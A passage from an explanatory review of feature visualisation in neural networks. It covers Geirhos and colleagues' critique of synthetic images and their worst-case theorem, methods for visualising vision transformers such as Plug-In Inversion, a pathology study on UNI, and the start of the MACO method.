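- a photograph of a class and a synthetic image for that class, s(synthetic)

They then rescaled the result:

score = (s(synthetic) − s(different)) / (s(same) − s(different))

For example, if the three similarities were 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12, the score would be (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10), or 0.1. The score is 1 when the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 when it resembles them no more than photographs of something else do.

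Comparing every pair of photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers used ten random classes, with ten synthetic images each, and a sample of the possible pairs. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the middle layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were about as different from those for a real cat as the activations for a photograph of a pizza were. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

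Synthetic images look unlike anything in the training data, which might explain the low scores. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar photographs would have the same effect, using ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and NINCO, which contains none of them. In both collections, two photographs of the same class still activated much more similar units than a synthetic image and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore does not explain the result, though synthetic images may be much more unusual than the photographs in either collection.

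Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their measurements support a narrower claim, that images made with the 2017 recipe for InceptionV1's class outputs produce very different activity from photographs in most layers. The researchers did not run this check on units inside the network, such as the curve detectors, because there is no agreed list of photographs showing what such a unit detects.

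The check also favours realistic images over images that show only what causes a unit's response. If photographs of cats often include sofas, units that respond to sofas make the photographs more similar to one another. An image containing only what causes the "cat" response would lack the sofa and so score lower. Geirhos and colleagues describe the opposite case, a unit that detects grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass the check for that unit without revealing that the cow was irrelevant. They therefore treat passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be trustworthy.

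Missing backgrounds are probably only part of the explanation for a score near 0. A synthetic cat should still share fur, eyes and paws with real cats, and the middle layers of InceptionV1 have units for these features. Such a low score suggests that the image activates those units quite differently from a photograph, or that other activity in the layer hides the resemblance.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

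The experiments cover particular images from particular networks, but Geirhos and colleagues also asked what activation maximisation could guarantee in principle. A unit is a function that takes an image and returns an activation. Even a perfect optimiser finds only where this function is highest and lowest, and its values there. On other images, the function could take almost any value between those two.

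The analysis assumes that every pixel value and the neuron's activation, f(x), lie between 0 and 1, and that the optimisation finds the true maximum and minimum, which gradient ascent rarely does. An observer receives the two resulting images and their activations, and may use any rule to predict f(x) for other images. The measure of success is the observer's largest error over all possible images.

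With no knowledge of f, the observer can always predict the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations. This prediction is never wrong by more than half the difference between them. The central theorem says that for broad classes of function, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every function in the class and every rule, there is a function in the same class with the same maximum and minimum for which the rule's largest error is at least

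(f_max − f_min)/2

The proof needs only two simple functions. Suppose there is one pixel, and the observer knows that the activation is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0, and highest at x = 1, where it is 1. Two possibilities are

- f₁(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), which stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1
- f₂(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there

At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Any prediction for that point is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two functions, and the observer cannot tell whether the activation there is close to its maximum or its minimum. Knowing that f is a neural network does not help, because both functions are tiny neural networks. Each function is flat at its lowest or highest value for a stretch, but tilting these stretches slightly would make the maximum and minimum unique and leave the gap between the functions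 almost as wide.

The theorem and its extensions cover the following classes.

| What the observer knows about f | Guaranteed accurate prediction of f(x)? | Guaranteed to tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It consists of flat or sloping linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic: raising any pixel never reverses its direction | No | No |
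| It is convex, or bowl-shaped | No, though the proven minimum error is a quarter of the range, not half | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The limit on slope is the most relevant to real networks. In the one-pixel example, both functions rise with a slope of 2. If the observer knew that the slope never exceeded 1, only the straight line f(x) = x would fit the two known points, and the visualisation would reveal the whole function. In networks vulnerable to adversarial images, a tiny change to the input can change the output sharply, so their slopes have no such small limit. Networks trained to resist adversarial images tend to have gentler slopes, which may help explain why such training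 also made synthetic images more helpful to participants in the study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel.

The result for weighted sums is more surprising, because activation maximisation should work well on such simple functions. It depends on the assumption that pixels lie between 0 and 1. With two pixels, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0), yet at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Limiting the image's length instead removes the ambiguity. For the two-pixel neuron with weights (3, 4), the best image of length 1 was (0.6, 0.8), with an output of 5. Multiplying the image by the output gives the weights, which determine the neuron's response to every input for which it is active. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that removing the limits on pixels or adding regularisation could make prediction reliable in this case.

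### How the theorem fits with people's success

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the 82 per cent accuracy that participants achieved with synthetic images. An observer's way of reading the images can work well for many units, but it would fail for other functions that could have produced the same images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that observers have no established way to know in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

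In the theorem, a trained network is any network that best fits some set of data, which need not contain photographs. Training on real photographs by the usual methods might make the misleading functions rare, so that people could interpret most units correctly. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open, since answering it would require knowing which functions training tends to produce. The human experiments provide some evidence that InceptionV1 has many units that people can interpret correctly, at least when they have to distinguish extreme cases.

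The theory also suggests that units should be easier to interpret if they behave more like simple functions. To test this, the researchers started from photographs that strongly activated 84 units of InceptionV1 and measured how much the gradient changed direction during optimisation. If a unit were a weighted sum, its gradient would not turn. Units whose gradients turned less in the first steps tended to score higher in the human experiment, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure, the distance of the optimisation path from a straight line, showed no relationship with the scores. The researchers regard the evidence as preliminary.

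Geirhos and colleagues note that their impossibility results also apply to the most strongly activating photographs, since two functions can agree on the top five or ten images and differ elsewhere. These results limit what anyone can infer from a few extreme inputs, whether photographs or synthesised images, but not what researchers can learn by also reading a unit's weights or testing it on new images, as Cammarata and colleagues did with the curve detectors.

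### Using synthetic images with other evidence

*Feature Visualization*, which advocated the method, had warned that it would never give a fully satisfactory understanding on its own, and recommended checking interpretations of the images against dataset examples. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion, and always combining them with photographs or other methods.

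In the occlusion test, participants given five photographs and four synthetic images as references did no better than those given only photographs. This is evidence that combining the two does not automatically help. But the synthetic images replaced four photographs instead of being added to a full set, and participants typically answered within 4 to 9 seconds. They had no chance to form a hypothesis, search for an image that would contradict it and try again, as researchers do when they use the images in a detailed study.

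These tests do not cover some uses of feature visualisation. Olah and colleagues suggested using optimisation to see how a feature develops during training, or how an image would have to change to excite a second neuron as well. Borowski and colleagues caution that their task cannot measure how useful the images are for other purposes, such as comparing networks.

The human experiments and the comparison of activations also tested only the 2017 method or adaptations of it. Borowski and colleagues left open whether other methods would do better, and some developers of later methods ran their own user studies. A better method could raise people's accuracy or produce activity closer to what photographs produce. The theorem would still apply if the method revealed only where a unit's response was highest and lowest, however natural the images looked.

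## Moving the method to vision transformers, 2022–2026

Most of the work described so far used convolutional networks, and much of it used only InceptionV1. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the transformer, a network for processing text, to images. They found that it could match or beat the best convolutional classifiers if it was first trained on a very large collection of images.

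Activation maximisation still works in a vision transformer (ViT) because gradients can be traced from any neuron back to the pixels. The harder problems were finding constraints that produced legible images and finding neurons whose images were interpretable.

### How a vision transformer processes an image

ViT-B/16 is the base size of the network, with patches 16 pixels wide. It classifies an image of 224 × 224 pixels as follows:

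1. Cut the image into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.
2. Multiply each patch by a matrix of learned weights. The result is a token, a vector that in this version also has 768 numbers.
3. Add one more token, called CLS for "classification", which starts with the same learned values for every image.
4. Add a learned vector to each token to mark its position.
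5. Pass the 197 tokens through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention layer, in which the tokens exchange information, followed by a feed-forward layer, which processes every token separately.
6. Compute the class scores from the final CLS token.

In an attention layer, the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key. The softmax function turns these dot products into weights, which the network uses to average the values. With only two tokens and dot products of 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, so the update would come mostly from the first token's value. Each attention layer of ViT-B/16 does this 12 times in parallel, with different learned parameters, and combines the results.

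The feed-forward layer widens each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinearity called GELU (a smoothed version of the ReLU), and narrows the result back to 768. It uses the same weights for every token. Both kinds of layer add their output to the token they received instead of replacing it, which is called a residual connection.

This design removes the local receptive field. The first attention layer connects every patch to every other, so a neuron in the first feed-forward layer can depend on any pixel in the image.

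A ViT also has no channels in the convolutional sense. One can take the same entry from all 196 patch tokens and arrange the values in a 14 × 14 grid, but the architecture does not guarantee that this grid is a map of the image. Attention may have moved information between patches, and the position vectors let the network treat the same pattern differently in different places. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position vectors contain no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the network has to learn how the patches fit together.

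Cutting an image into 16 × 16 patches and multiplying each by the same matrix is equivalent to a convolution with 16 × 16 filters and a stride of 16. As with other strided convolutions, the gradient can therefore contain a repeating pattern, in this case every 16 pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi saw such a pattern when they computed small changes to photographs that would make a network misclassify them. The changes for ViT-B/16 formed a visible grid, while those for a ResNet had little or no such structure. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that the patches may be the cause. Jitter should help, as it does in convolutional networks, but the shifts have to span a whole patch for each pixel to be multiplied by all the weights.

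### Why the best penalty for convolutional networks could not be reused

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepInversion, a method that produced unusually realistic class images from convolutional networks. It relies on batch normalisation, a kind of layer found in most convolutional networks of the time.

During training, a batch-normalisation layer measures the mean and variance of each channel over the current batch of images and uses them to rescale the channel. It also keeps running averages of both, so that the finished network can process one image at a time. These averages are a rough record of how real images activate each channel, and they are available to anyone who has the network.

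DeepInversion optimises a batch of images together and penalises them if they activate the channels differently from the training images:

R(x) = Σ ‖μₗ(x) − μ̂ₗ‖ + Σ ‖σ²ₗ(x) − σ̂²ₗ‖

Here μₗ(x) and σ²ₗ(x) are the means and variances that the synthetic images produce in layer l, the symbols with hats are the stored values, and the sums run over all layers. Suppose a layer has one channel, with a stored mean of 0.5 and a stored variance of 0.2. If a synthetic batch produces a mean of 2 and a variance of 3, the penalty from this layer is 1.5 + 2.8 = 4.3. Static that excites the class output usually produces abnormal activity somewhere in the network, so it receives a large penalty even if a simpler formula based on its pixels would give a small one.

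Yin and colleagues tested how much the images had in common with real ones by training a new, smaller network on them alone. They computed the images from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. With no constraint on the images, the new network reached 13.61 per cent accuracy, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. With penalties on squared length and total variation, it reached 29.98 per cent. With the feature penalty added, it reached 91.43 per cent, compared with 95.42 per cent for the original network. This is strong evidence that the feature penalty restored properties of real photographs that networks use, though the test did not measure whether people could interpret the images.

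ViTs use layer normalisation instead, which rescales each token using the mean and variance of that token's own values. It calculates these anew for every image and stores no averages from training, so DeepInversion has nothing to compare the synthetic images with. A researcher with the training images could calculate suitable averages, but DeepInversion was designed for cases where those images are unavailable.

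### Plug-In Inversion

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, wanted a method that did not depend on the architecture or require adjusting the strength of several penalties for every new network. Their method has no penalty terms and instead alters the image during optimisation, as transformation robustness does. They believed they were the first to compute recognisable class images from ViTs.

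The program maximises the logarithm of the class's probability and combines five techniques: jitter, gradual enlargement of the picture (here called zoom), centring, ColorShift and ensembling. The first two date back to DeepDream.

Centring means optimising a small square, then extending it outwards by adding a border of random noise. Since the first square becomes the middle of the picture, the main object tends to form there. Centring and zoom run together in seven stages. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the program starts with 28 × 28 pixels of noise. Each stage stretches the current picture by 14 pixels in both height and width, surrounds it with a border of noise 7 pixels wide, and optimises the result for 400 steps. The pictures optimised in the seven stages are therefore 56, 84, 112, 140, 168, 196 and 224 pixels wide.

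ColorShift changes the colours at random before the image enters the network:

ColorShift(x) = σx − μ

The program draws σ and μ separately for red, green and blue. The value of μ lies between −1 and 1, and σ lies between e⁻¹ and e, or about 0.37 and 2.72. If two neighbouring pixels have red values of 0.2 and 0.6, then with σ = 2 and μ = 0.5 they become −0.1 and 0.7. Both values change, but the second pixel is still redder, so the edge between them remains. A pattern that excites the class only at exact colour values loses its effect.

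ColorShift gives images unnatural colours. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that this improves them because the optimisation can't rely on colours and has to raise the class score with meaningful shapes. Their evidence comes from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, a kind of network that is easier to visualise than most. Without ColorShift, images were noisy under a weak total-variation penalty and blurred under a strong one. The strength of the penalty hardly mattered once ColorShift was added, and the method also worked with no penalty.

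Ensembling applies up to 32 different ColorShifts to the image at each step and averages the results. Larger ensembles gave slightly better images, but one or two copies gave satisfactory ones. Small ensembles are useful for ViTs, which leave less graphics memory for extra copies.

The team chose all the settings on an ordinary ResNet-50 and used them unchanged on dozens of networks. To measure the results, they computed one image per ImageNet class from ViT-B/32, a version with larger patches, and classified the images with a range of other networks. They did the same with DeepDream, which in this comparison means gradient ascent with penalties on squared length and total variation. They repeated the test with ResMLP-36, which processes patches with fully connected layers instead of attention.

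| Network that supplied the images | Method | Classified correctly | Correct class among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% | 89.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | DeepDream | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| ResMLP-36 | Plug-In Inversion | 49.2% | 62.0% |
| ResMLP-36 | DeepDream | 51.3% | 61.3% |

ViT-B/32 classified every image from both methods correctly, so its own score could not show which images were better. Scores from other networks are more informative, because a pattern that exploits a quirk of one network often fails on another. By this measure, Plug-In Inversion was much better than DeepDream for the ViT but no better for ResMLP. Most of the other networks scored Plug-In Inversion's ResMLP images higher, but a few scored DeepDream's much higher.

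The comparison has two limitations. DeepDream's results depend heavily on how strong its penalties are, as Ghiasi and colleagues stress, so some of the gap for the ViT could come from poorly suited settings. The classifiers also learned from much the same photographs and may share weaknesses, so their agreement doesn't prove that a person would recognise the object. The published examples do contain recognisable volcanoes and animals, though in unnatural colours.

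The team also combined the two approaches, which was possible with convolutional networks but not with ViTs. They ran Plug-In Inversion first and used its result as the starting image for DeepInversion, which largely kept the layout and made the colours and textures more natural.

### Computing images for neurons inside a transformer

Plug-In Inversion visualises only classes. Later in the same year, largely the same team turned to neurons inside the network. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, defined a target similar to a channel by taking entry i of every patch's vector in layer l and adding up the values. Written with fₗ,ᵢ,ₚ for that entry at patch p, the problem is

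x* = argmax Σₖ [ Σₚ fₗ,ᵢ,ₚ(aₖ(x)) − λTV(aₖ(x)) ]

where TV is the total variation, λ is the strength of that penalty, and aₖ(x) is one of several randomly altered copies of the image. The program uses these settings:

- It makes eight altered copies at each step and adds up their results, for 400 steps.
- It shifts each copy by up to 32 pixels in both directions, which is two patch widths in ViT-B/16.
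- It applies ColorShift to each copy.
- It adds random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation that falls steadily from 0.5 at the start to 0 at the end.
- It uses Adam, with a learning rate that falls from 0.1 to 0, and sets λ to 0.00005.

The noise, which the researchers call Gaussian smoothing, averages the neuron's response over slightly different images, so the gradient favours changes that raise the activation in all of them. It doesn't blur the image. Strong noise at the start obscures fine patterns, and gradually reducing it lets detail form later. Generating an image took at most 90 seconds on one graphics card.

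Results depended strongly on the choice of neuron. The researchers first tried individual entries of the keys, queries and values in the attention layers. High-frequency patterns dominated these images, and early layers were indistinguishable from deep ones. Images for the input of the attention layers were roughly interpretable in early blocks but less so in deeper ones. The same method gave much clearer images for the 3,072 neurons inside the feed-forward layer, taken just after the GELU. The team used these neurons for nearly all of their later work, and published images from 38 ViTs and related networks to show that the method worked on more than one model.

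They hypothesise that the difference comes from crowding. Outside the feed-forward layer, a token has only 768 numbers to hold all the network's information about a patch. If it has to hold more than 768 features, each number must contribute to several, as in InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons. The feed-forward layer is wider, so it has room to keep features separate. The deterioration with depth fits this hypothesis, since deeper layers presumably represent more kinds of feature, but nobody counted the features or varied the width.

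Width isn't the only difference between these parts of the network. The network uses queries and keys only through their dot products, so rotating them all in the same way wouldn't change its behaviour. For example, a query of (1, 0) and a key of (3, 4) give a score of 3. Rotated by 90 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (−4, 3), and the score is still 3, although the key's first entry has changed from 3 to −4. A single entry of a key therefore need not mean anything on its own, however wide the key is. The GELU rules out such rotations inside the feed-forward layer because it acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately. The experiment compared a narrow part of the network with a wide part that also has a nonlinearity, so it can't show whether the width or the nonlinearity makes the images clearer.

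### From textures to objects

In ViT-B/32, the images for early layers show edges and textures, those for middle layers show more specialised parts, and those for deep layers show whole objects. Convolutional networks show the same progression, partly because their early neurons have small receptive fields. Early neurons in a ViT can respond to the whole image, so the architecture does not force the network to begin with textures. If the images are representative, the network learned this order in training.

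The evidence is a set of selected images judged by eye. In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) reached a different view of the earliest stage without optimisation. They took the 16 × 16 filters that turn patches into tokens and multiplied each pixel of a photograph by the corresponding weight. One filter seemed to bring out elephants and fish, and another dogs and cats, so they concluded that the first tokens already carry rich information about objects. But these pictures are made from the photograph itself, so an elephant's outline would show through almost any filter, and a single weighted sum of the pixels in a patch can't identify an elephant. An image optimised from noise contains no photograph, so any shape in it must come from the network or the constraints.

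### Whether a patch's token describes that patch

Ghiasi and colleagues paired each optimised image with real photographs that strongly activated the neuron and with a map of the neuron's activation at every patch. For one neuron in the fifth layer, the optimised image resembled gravel. One of the photographs that strongly activated this neuron showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the map was bright over the gravel and dark over the lizard. Such maps often traced the outline of whatever the neuron responded to.

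The maps come from photographs, so they don't depend on how well the optimisation worked. The team also tested many neurons to see whether each activation depends on the content of its own patch. For each neuron, they took the most strongly activating photographs and called a patch active if its activation was above 0.5. They blacked out all the inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones, and counted how many patches remained active. If each activation depends on its own patch, hiding 40 per cent of the active patches should leave about 60 per cent active. The count fell proportionally in every layer except the last.

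Patches thus keep their own content through most of the network, although attention would allow them to lose it. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* had already found that ViTs preserve spatial information, and that residual connections strongly carry features from lower to higher layers. These connections probably help patches keep their content, since each layer only adds to what a token already contains. For activation maximisation, summing one entry over all the patches is therefore a reasonable counterpart to a convolutional channel, although it took experiments to establish that patches keep their content.

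In the last layer, the maps were nearly uniform. A neuron that responded to shopping trolleys was active all over the picture. Two further experiments on ViT-B/16 examined what happens there:

1. The researchers kept the CLS token out of the first 11 blocks, so the patches exchanged information only with one another. Before the last block, they inserted a CLS token that they had computed without any image, so it was the same every time. The network still classified 78.61 per cent of the ImageNet validation images correctly, against 84.20 per cent normally.
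2. They applied the final classification layer, which normally reads the CLS token, to the final token of each patch instead, with no further training. The average patch gave the right class for 75.75 per cent of images, and the best position gave it for 80.16 per cent.

They conclude that the last block works like a learned form of average pooling, which spreads information from the whole image to all tokens. The second experiment supports this well, because a token with information about only its own patch could not lead to the right class so often. It doesn't quite show that all tokens end up with the same information, as the team suggests, since two tokens can differ in many ways and still lead to the same class. The first experiment shows that the CLS token can collect most of the information it needs in a single block, but not how much it normally collects earlier. The altered network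 made errors on 21.4 per cent of images instead of 15.8, perhaps because the earlier blocks contribute something or because the unfamiliar token disturbed the last block.

### Backgrounds and the problem of training data

The team noticed that images computed from ViTs had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks. One neuron's image appeared to show grass and snow, and when the ViT was given a photograph of a wolf, that neuron was active only in the area around the animal. The team therefore asked whether ViTs make more use of backgrounds when they classify photographs.

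ImageNet includes rectangles marking the objects in some of its training photographs. The researchers blacked out either the rectangle or everything outside it and measured how often the correct class was among the network's top five predictions. The first two columns of numbers below give the resulting accuracy as a share of the network's accuracy on whole images.

| Network | Background only | Object only | Whole image |
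|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 31.59% | 95.64% | 99.22% |
| ViT-B/32 | 28.10% | 93.91% | 98.44% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.69% | 89.69% | 98.00% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.68% | 90.74% | 98.85% |

This experiment properly tests a guess that came from optimised images. The ViTs recognised more classes from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was missing, which would be surprising if they simply relied more on backgrounds. Both results would follow if ViTs coped better with any large black area, whatever it covered. Ghiasi and colleagues say that ViTs do better when either the foreground or the background is missing.

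The networks had also seen these photographs during training, which explains their very high scores on whole images. A network that had memorised a photograph might recognise it from the background. But memorisation is unlikely to fully explain why ViT-B/32 did much better than ResNet-152 on backgrounds, because ResNet-152 did slightly better on whole images.

A more serious difficulty is that the two groups of networks were probably trained on different data. The convolutional networks came from a standard library, whose ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The ViTs came from another source and were very probably trained in the same way as *vit-base-patch16-384*, a published version of ViT-B/16. According to its Hugging Face page, that model was trained on 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, and then on ImageNet. Dosovitskiy and colleagues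 found that ViTs trained only on ImageNet, without strong regularisation, score a few points below ResNets of similar size, whereas the ViT-B/16 in this study reached 84.20 per cent.

A network trained on 21,000 classes may have learned much more about grass, snow and water than one trained on 1,000. The ViTs' advantage with backgrounds could therefore come from the training data, the architecture or both. The same doubt applies to the team's finding that removing high-frequency detail from photographs harmed ResNets much more than ViTs. A fair test would use networks trained on the same images in the same way. The team computed neuron images for DeiT, a family of ViTs designed to need less training data, but the background results don't include it.

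A similar difference has disappeared before. *Vision Transformer Visualization* reports that early studies found ViTs more robust than convolutional networks to several kinds of change, but a later study designed to compare them fairly found no advantage against adversarial examples.

### Abstract concepts in CLIP transformers

Some versions of CLIP use a ViT to process images. Ghiasi and colleagues looked in these ViTs for features absent from ViTs trained only to classify, much as Goh and colleagues had done with CLIP's convolutional networks.

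The image computed for one neuron in the tenth layer contained what looked like skulls and tombstones. The photographs that activated it most also showed bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons, so the researchers described it as a detector of morbidity. For another neuron, the computed image showed a disco ball and the photographs showed loudspeakers, portable stereos, a record player and a performer, so the researchers took the common theme to be music. A neuron in the fifth layer seemed to respond to pictures made of separate panels, such as before-and-after pictures. Other neurons seemed to respond to views from above or to many copies of the same object. The researchers suggest that CLIP learned these features because captions contain prepositions and adjectives as well as the names of objects.

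The optimised images contributed little to these descriptions. The image of a disco ball alone would suggest a disco ball detector, and only the photographs point to music. Each description is based on one computed image and a handful of the most active photographs, so it does not cover moderate activations. Goh and colleagues had also examined weaker activations and tested their ideas with printed words. Nobody did either here, so the "morbidity" detector might actually respond to, for example, the imagery of horror films.

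The comparison with ordinary classifiers has the same weakness as the one about backgrounds. CLIP learns from captions, but it also learns from a much larger and more varied collection of pictures than those classifiers do, and either difference could produce a neuron for music.

### Other recipes, other layers

Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same method to three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. They optimised Fourier coordinates and used random transformations, as in the 2017 recipe. For neurons inside the ViT, they summed one of the 768 entries of a block's output over all tokens. These outputs are the narrow vectors that the crowding hypothesis predicts will be hard to read.

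The results cover the first five layers. The images show dots, lines and stripes in the first two layers, more structure in the next two, and complex patterns across the whole picture in the fifth. This agrees with the finding that the narrow vectors are readable in early layers, but leaves the deeper layers untested.

For class outputs, the ViT's images still had the red and black spots of a ladybird or the orange wings of a monarch butterfly, but the images were more diffuse than those from the convolutional networks and had no clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which combines information from the whole image. They also note that larger networks tended to give more abstract images. Their ViT had 86 million weights and the largest of their convolutional networks about 26 million, so the experiment can't show whether attention or network size caused the difference.

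The recipe may also be at fault, because researchers had developed it on convolutional networks. Two other results support this. *VITAL* (2025) reports that most earlier methods also struggled to give interpretable class images for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. In the tests by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, people who had seen real photographs predicted the responses of ViT units nearly as well as those of units in other networks. Many ViT units evidently respond to something people can understand, even if the synthetic images don't show it.

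### Testing the images on pathologists

Medical images are a useful test because experts already agree on names for what they contain. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied UNI, a large ViT trained on microscope images of tissue. They left its weights unchanged and added one layer to classify either nine tissue types found in bowel cancer samples or eleven cancer types from several organs.

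They then maximised each class's logit for 8,192 steps, again in Fourier coordinates. Four pathologists labelled these images and real scans. The researchers measured how well the pathologists agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the nine tissue types, kappa was 0.75 on real scans and 0.31 on synthetic images. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, then two of them agreed on about 78 per cent of the scans and 39 per cent of the synthetic images.

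Some classes remained recognisable. The image for fat tissue showed large empty spaces with thin walls, and the one for lymphocytes, a kind of immune cell, showed densely packed small nuclei. Pathologists often confused smooth muscle with connective tissue around the tumour, since both consist of long, pink-stained fibres. Agreement was much lower for the eleven cancers. The images for colon, lung and prostate cancer showed similar gland-like shapes, and pathologists mistook breast cancer for kidney cancer.

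The team also built activation atlases from UNI's CLS token, following the approach of Carter and colleagues but changing the target. Carter and colleagues rewarded activity that pointed in the same direction as the average vector v of a grid cell. The team instead minimised the squared distance ‖h − v‖², where h is the vector that the synthetic image produces. This matches the strength of the activity as well as its direction, so the method is closer to inversion than to maximisation.

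The researchers chose layer 14 of UNI after looking at atlases of the nine tissue types for all 24 layers. Earlier layers separated the tissues poorly, and later ones gave more detailed but fragmented pictures. The CLS token in layer 14 already distinguished many kinds of tissue, whereas the experiment with a missing CLS token in ViT-B/16 had suggested that this token matters little before the last block. UNI was trained differently and has twice as many layers, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat ViT-B/16 as typical.

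Agreement on the atlas images depended on how fine the categories were:

| Categories | Kappa for atlas images |
|---|---|
| Nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| A few cancers with very different appearances | 0.82 |
| Eleven cancers, with similar gland-forming cancers grouped together | 0.37 |
| Eleven cancers, each with its own label | 0.11 |

Pathologists also agreed less on real scans when the categories were finer. Gustav and colleagues therefore conclude that the ambiguity comes from the similarity of the diseases and not from a fault in the visualisations. This is a reasonable explanation of the general trend, since no method could make two cancers look more different than they are, but it can't explain the results for the nine tissue types. Pathologists agreed well on real scans of these tissues and the classifier was right 92 per cent of the time, but agreement on the class images was less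 than half as high. The class images either lacked much of what the experts and the network used to tell the tissues apart, or showed it in a form the experts could not recognise.

Agreement among experts also doesn't show that the network relies on what they recognised. The team describes the images as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations. It generated them from one trained model per task and recommends that future work check whether different random starts and optimisation settings produce the same images.

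## Keeping the image natural in deeper networks and transformers, 2023–2025

The 2017 recipe removed most of the fine noise from images for InceptionV1, but the noise returned when researchers applied it to a vision transformer. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the recipe's Fourier coordinates to maximise each of a ViT's 1,000 ImageNet logits, making ten images per class. On average, these images had far more energy at high frequencies than the ImageNet training photographs. The team did not see this excess in older convolutional networks such as LeNet and VGG.

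### Why slowing fine detail was not enough

The recipe's 1/f weights, where f is a wave's frequency, slow the growth of fine detail but don't limit how large it can get. With Adam, a wave of frequency 64 changes about 1/64 as fast as a wave of frequency 1. But if its gradient always points the same way, over 2,560 rounds it changes 40 times as much as the coarse wave does in one round. The coarse wave may end up almost unchanged if its gradient keeps changing direction. Fel and colleagues suggest that the weights stop working in very deep networks, so high frequencies eventually appear in the image. They report that adding more random transformations did not solve the problem.

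Zhu and Cangelosi wrote in 2025 that optimising in the frequency domain inherently suppresses high-frequency artefacts. The measurement on the ViT is evidence against this as a general claim. Their formula also omits the 1/f weights, without which plain gradient ascent favours low frequencies no more than it does when optimising pixels directly.

The noise in a ViT's gradients probably has a different origin from the noise in a convolutional network's. Muzellec and colleagues traced high frequencies in convolutional networks mainly to max-pooling, which a standard ViT does not use. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, attribute the grid-like patterns in ViT gradients to attention and to the step that turns patches into tokens. They write each layer as

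F(X) = L(X)·X + B

where X holds the tokens, B is a constant, and L(X) is a linear operation that itself depends on X, as attention weights do. By the product rule, the gradient contains L(X) plus a term for how fast L changes with X. That extra term can be large even when L hardly varies.

Suppose a layer takes a single number and computes F(x) = (1 + 0.01 sin 100x)·x. The factor in brackets stays within 1 per cent of 1, but it changes so quickly that the derivative of F near x = 1 swings between about 0 and 2 when x moves by 0.03. Gradient ascent on such a layer would take very different steps from almost identical inputs. Such rapid changes in the derivative are a plausible source of the excess noise in optimised images, but Wróbel and colleagues did not demonstrate the link, since they studied attribution maps.

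### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues replaced the weights with a strict constraint, in a method they call magnitude constrained optimisation, or MACO. The Fourier transform represents each wave in an image by a complex number, z = re^(iφ). The magnitude r is the strength of the wave, and the phase φ determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average in natural images and optimises only the phases:

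φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(re^(iφ))))], with r = the average of |F(x)| over natural images

Here F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ converts the waves back into an image, τ is a random alteration of that image, E is the average over those alterations, and a is the target.

The pattern of black and white stripes described earlier shows why phases alone can produce recognisable shapes. The stripes have sharp borders only because their component waves all rise at the same places. Shifting each wave by a random amount leaves its strength unchanged but turns the stripes into an irregular ripple with no clear borders. Fel and colleagues optimised phase because experiments on human vision had found that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

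Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's length, since the sum of the squared pixel values is proportional to the sum of the squared magnitudes. Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of the whole image in 2009. MACO in effect does this for each frequency separately, so fine noise cannot grow at the expense of broad shapes.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute the average magnitude of every wave over a collection of photographs, such as ImageNet. This is necessary only once.
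2. Choose a starting phase for every wave.
3. Combine the phases with the fixed magnitudes and convert the result into an image.
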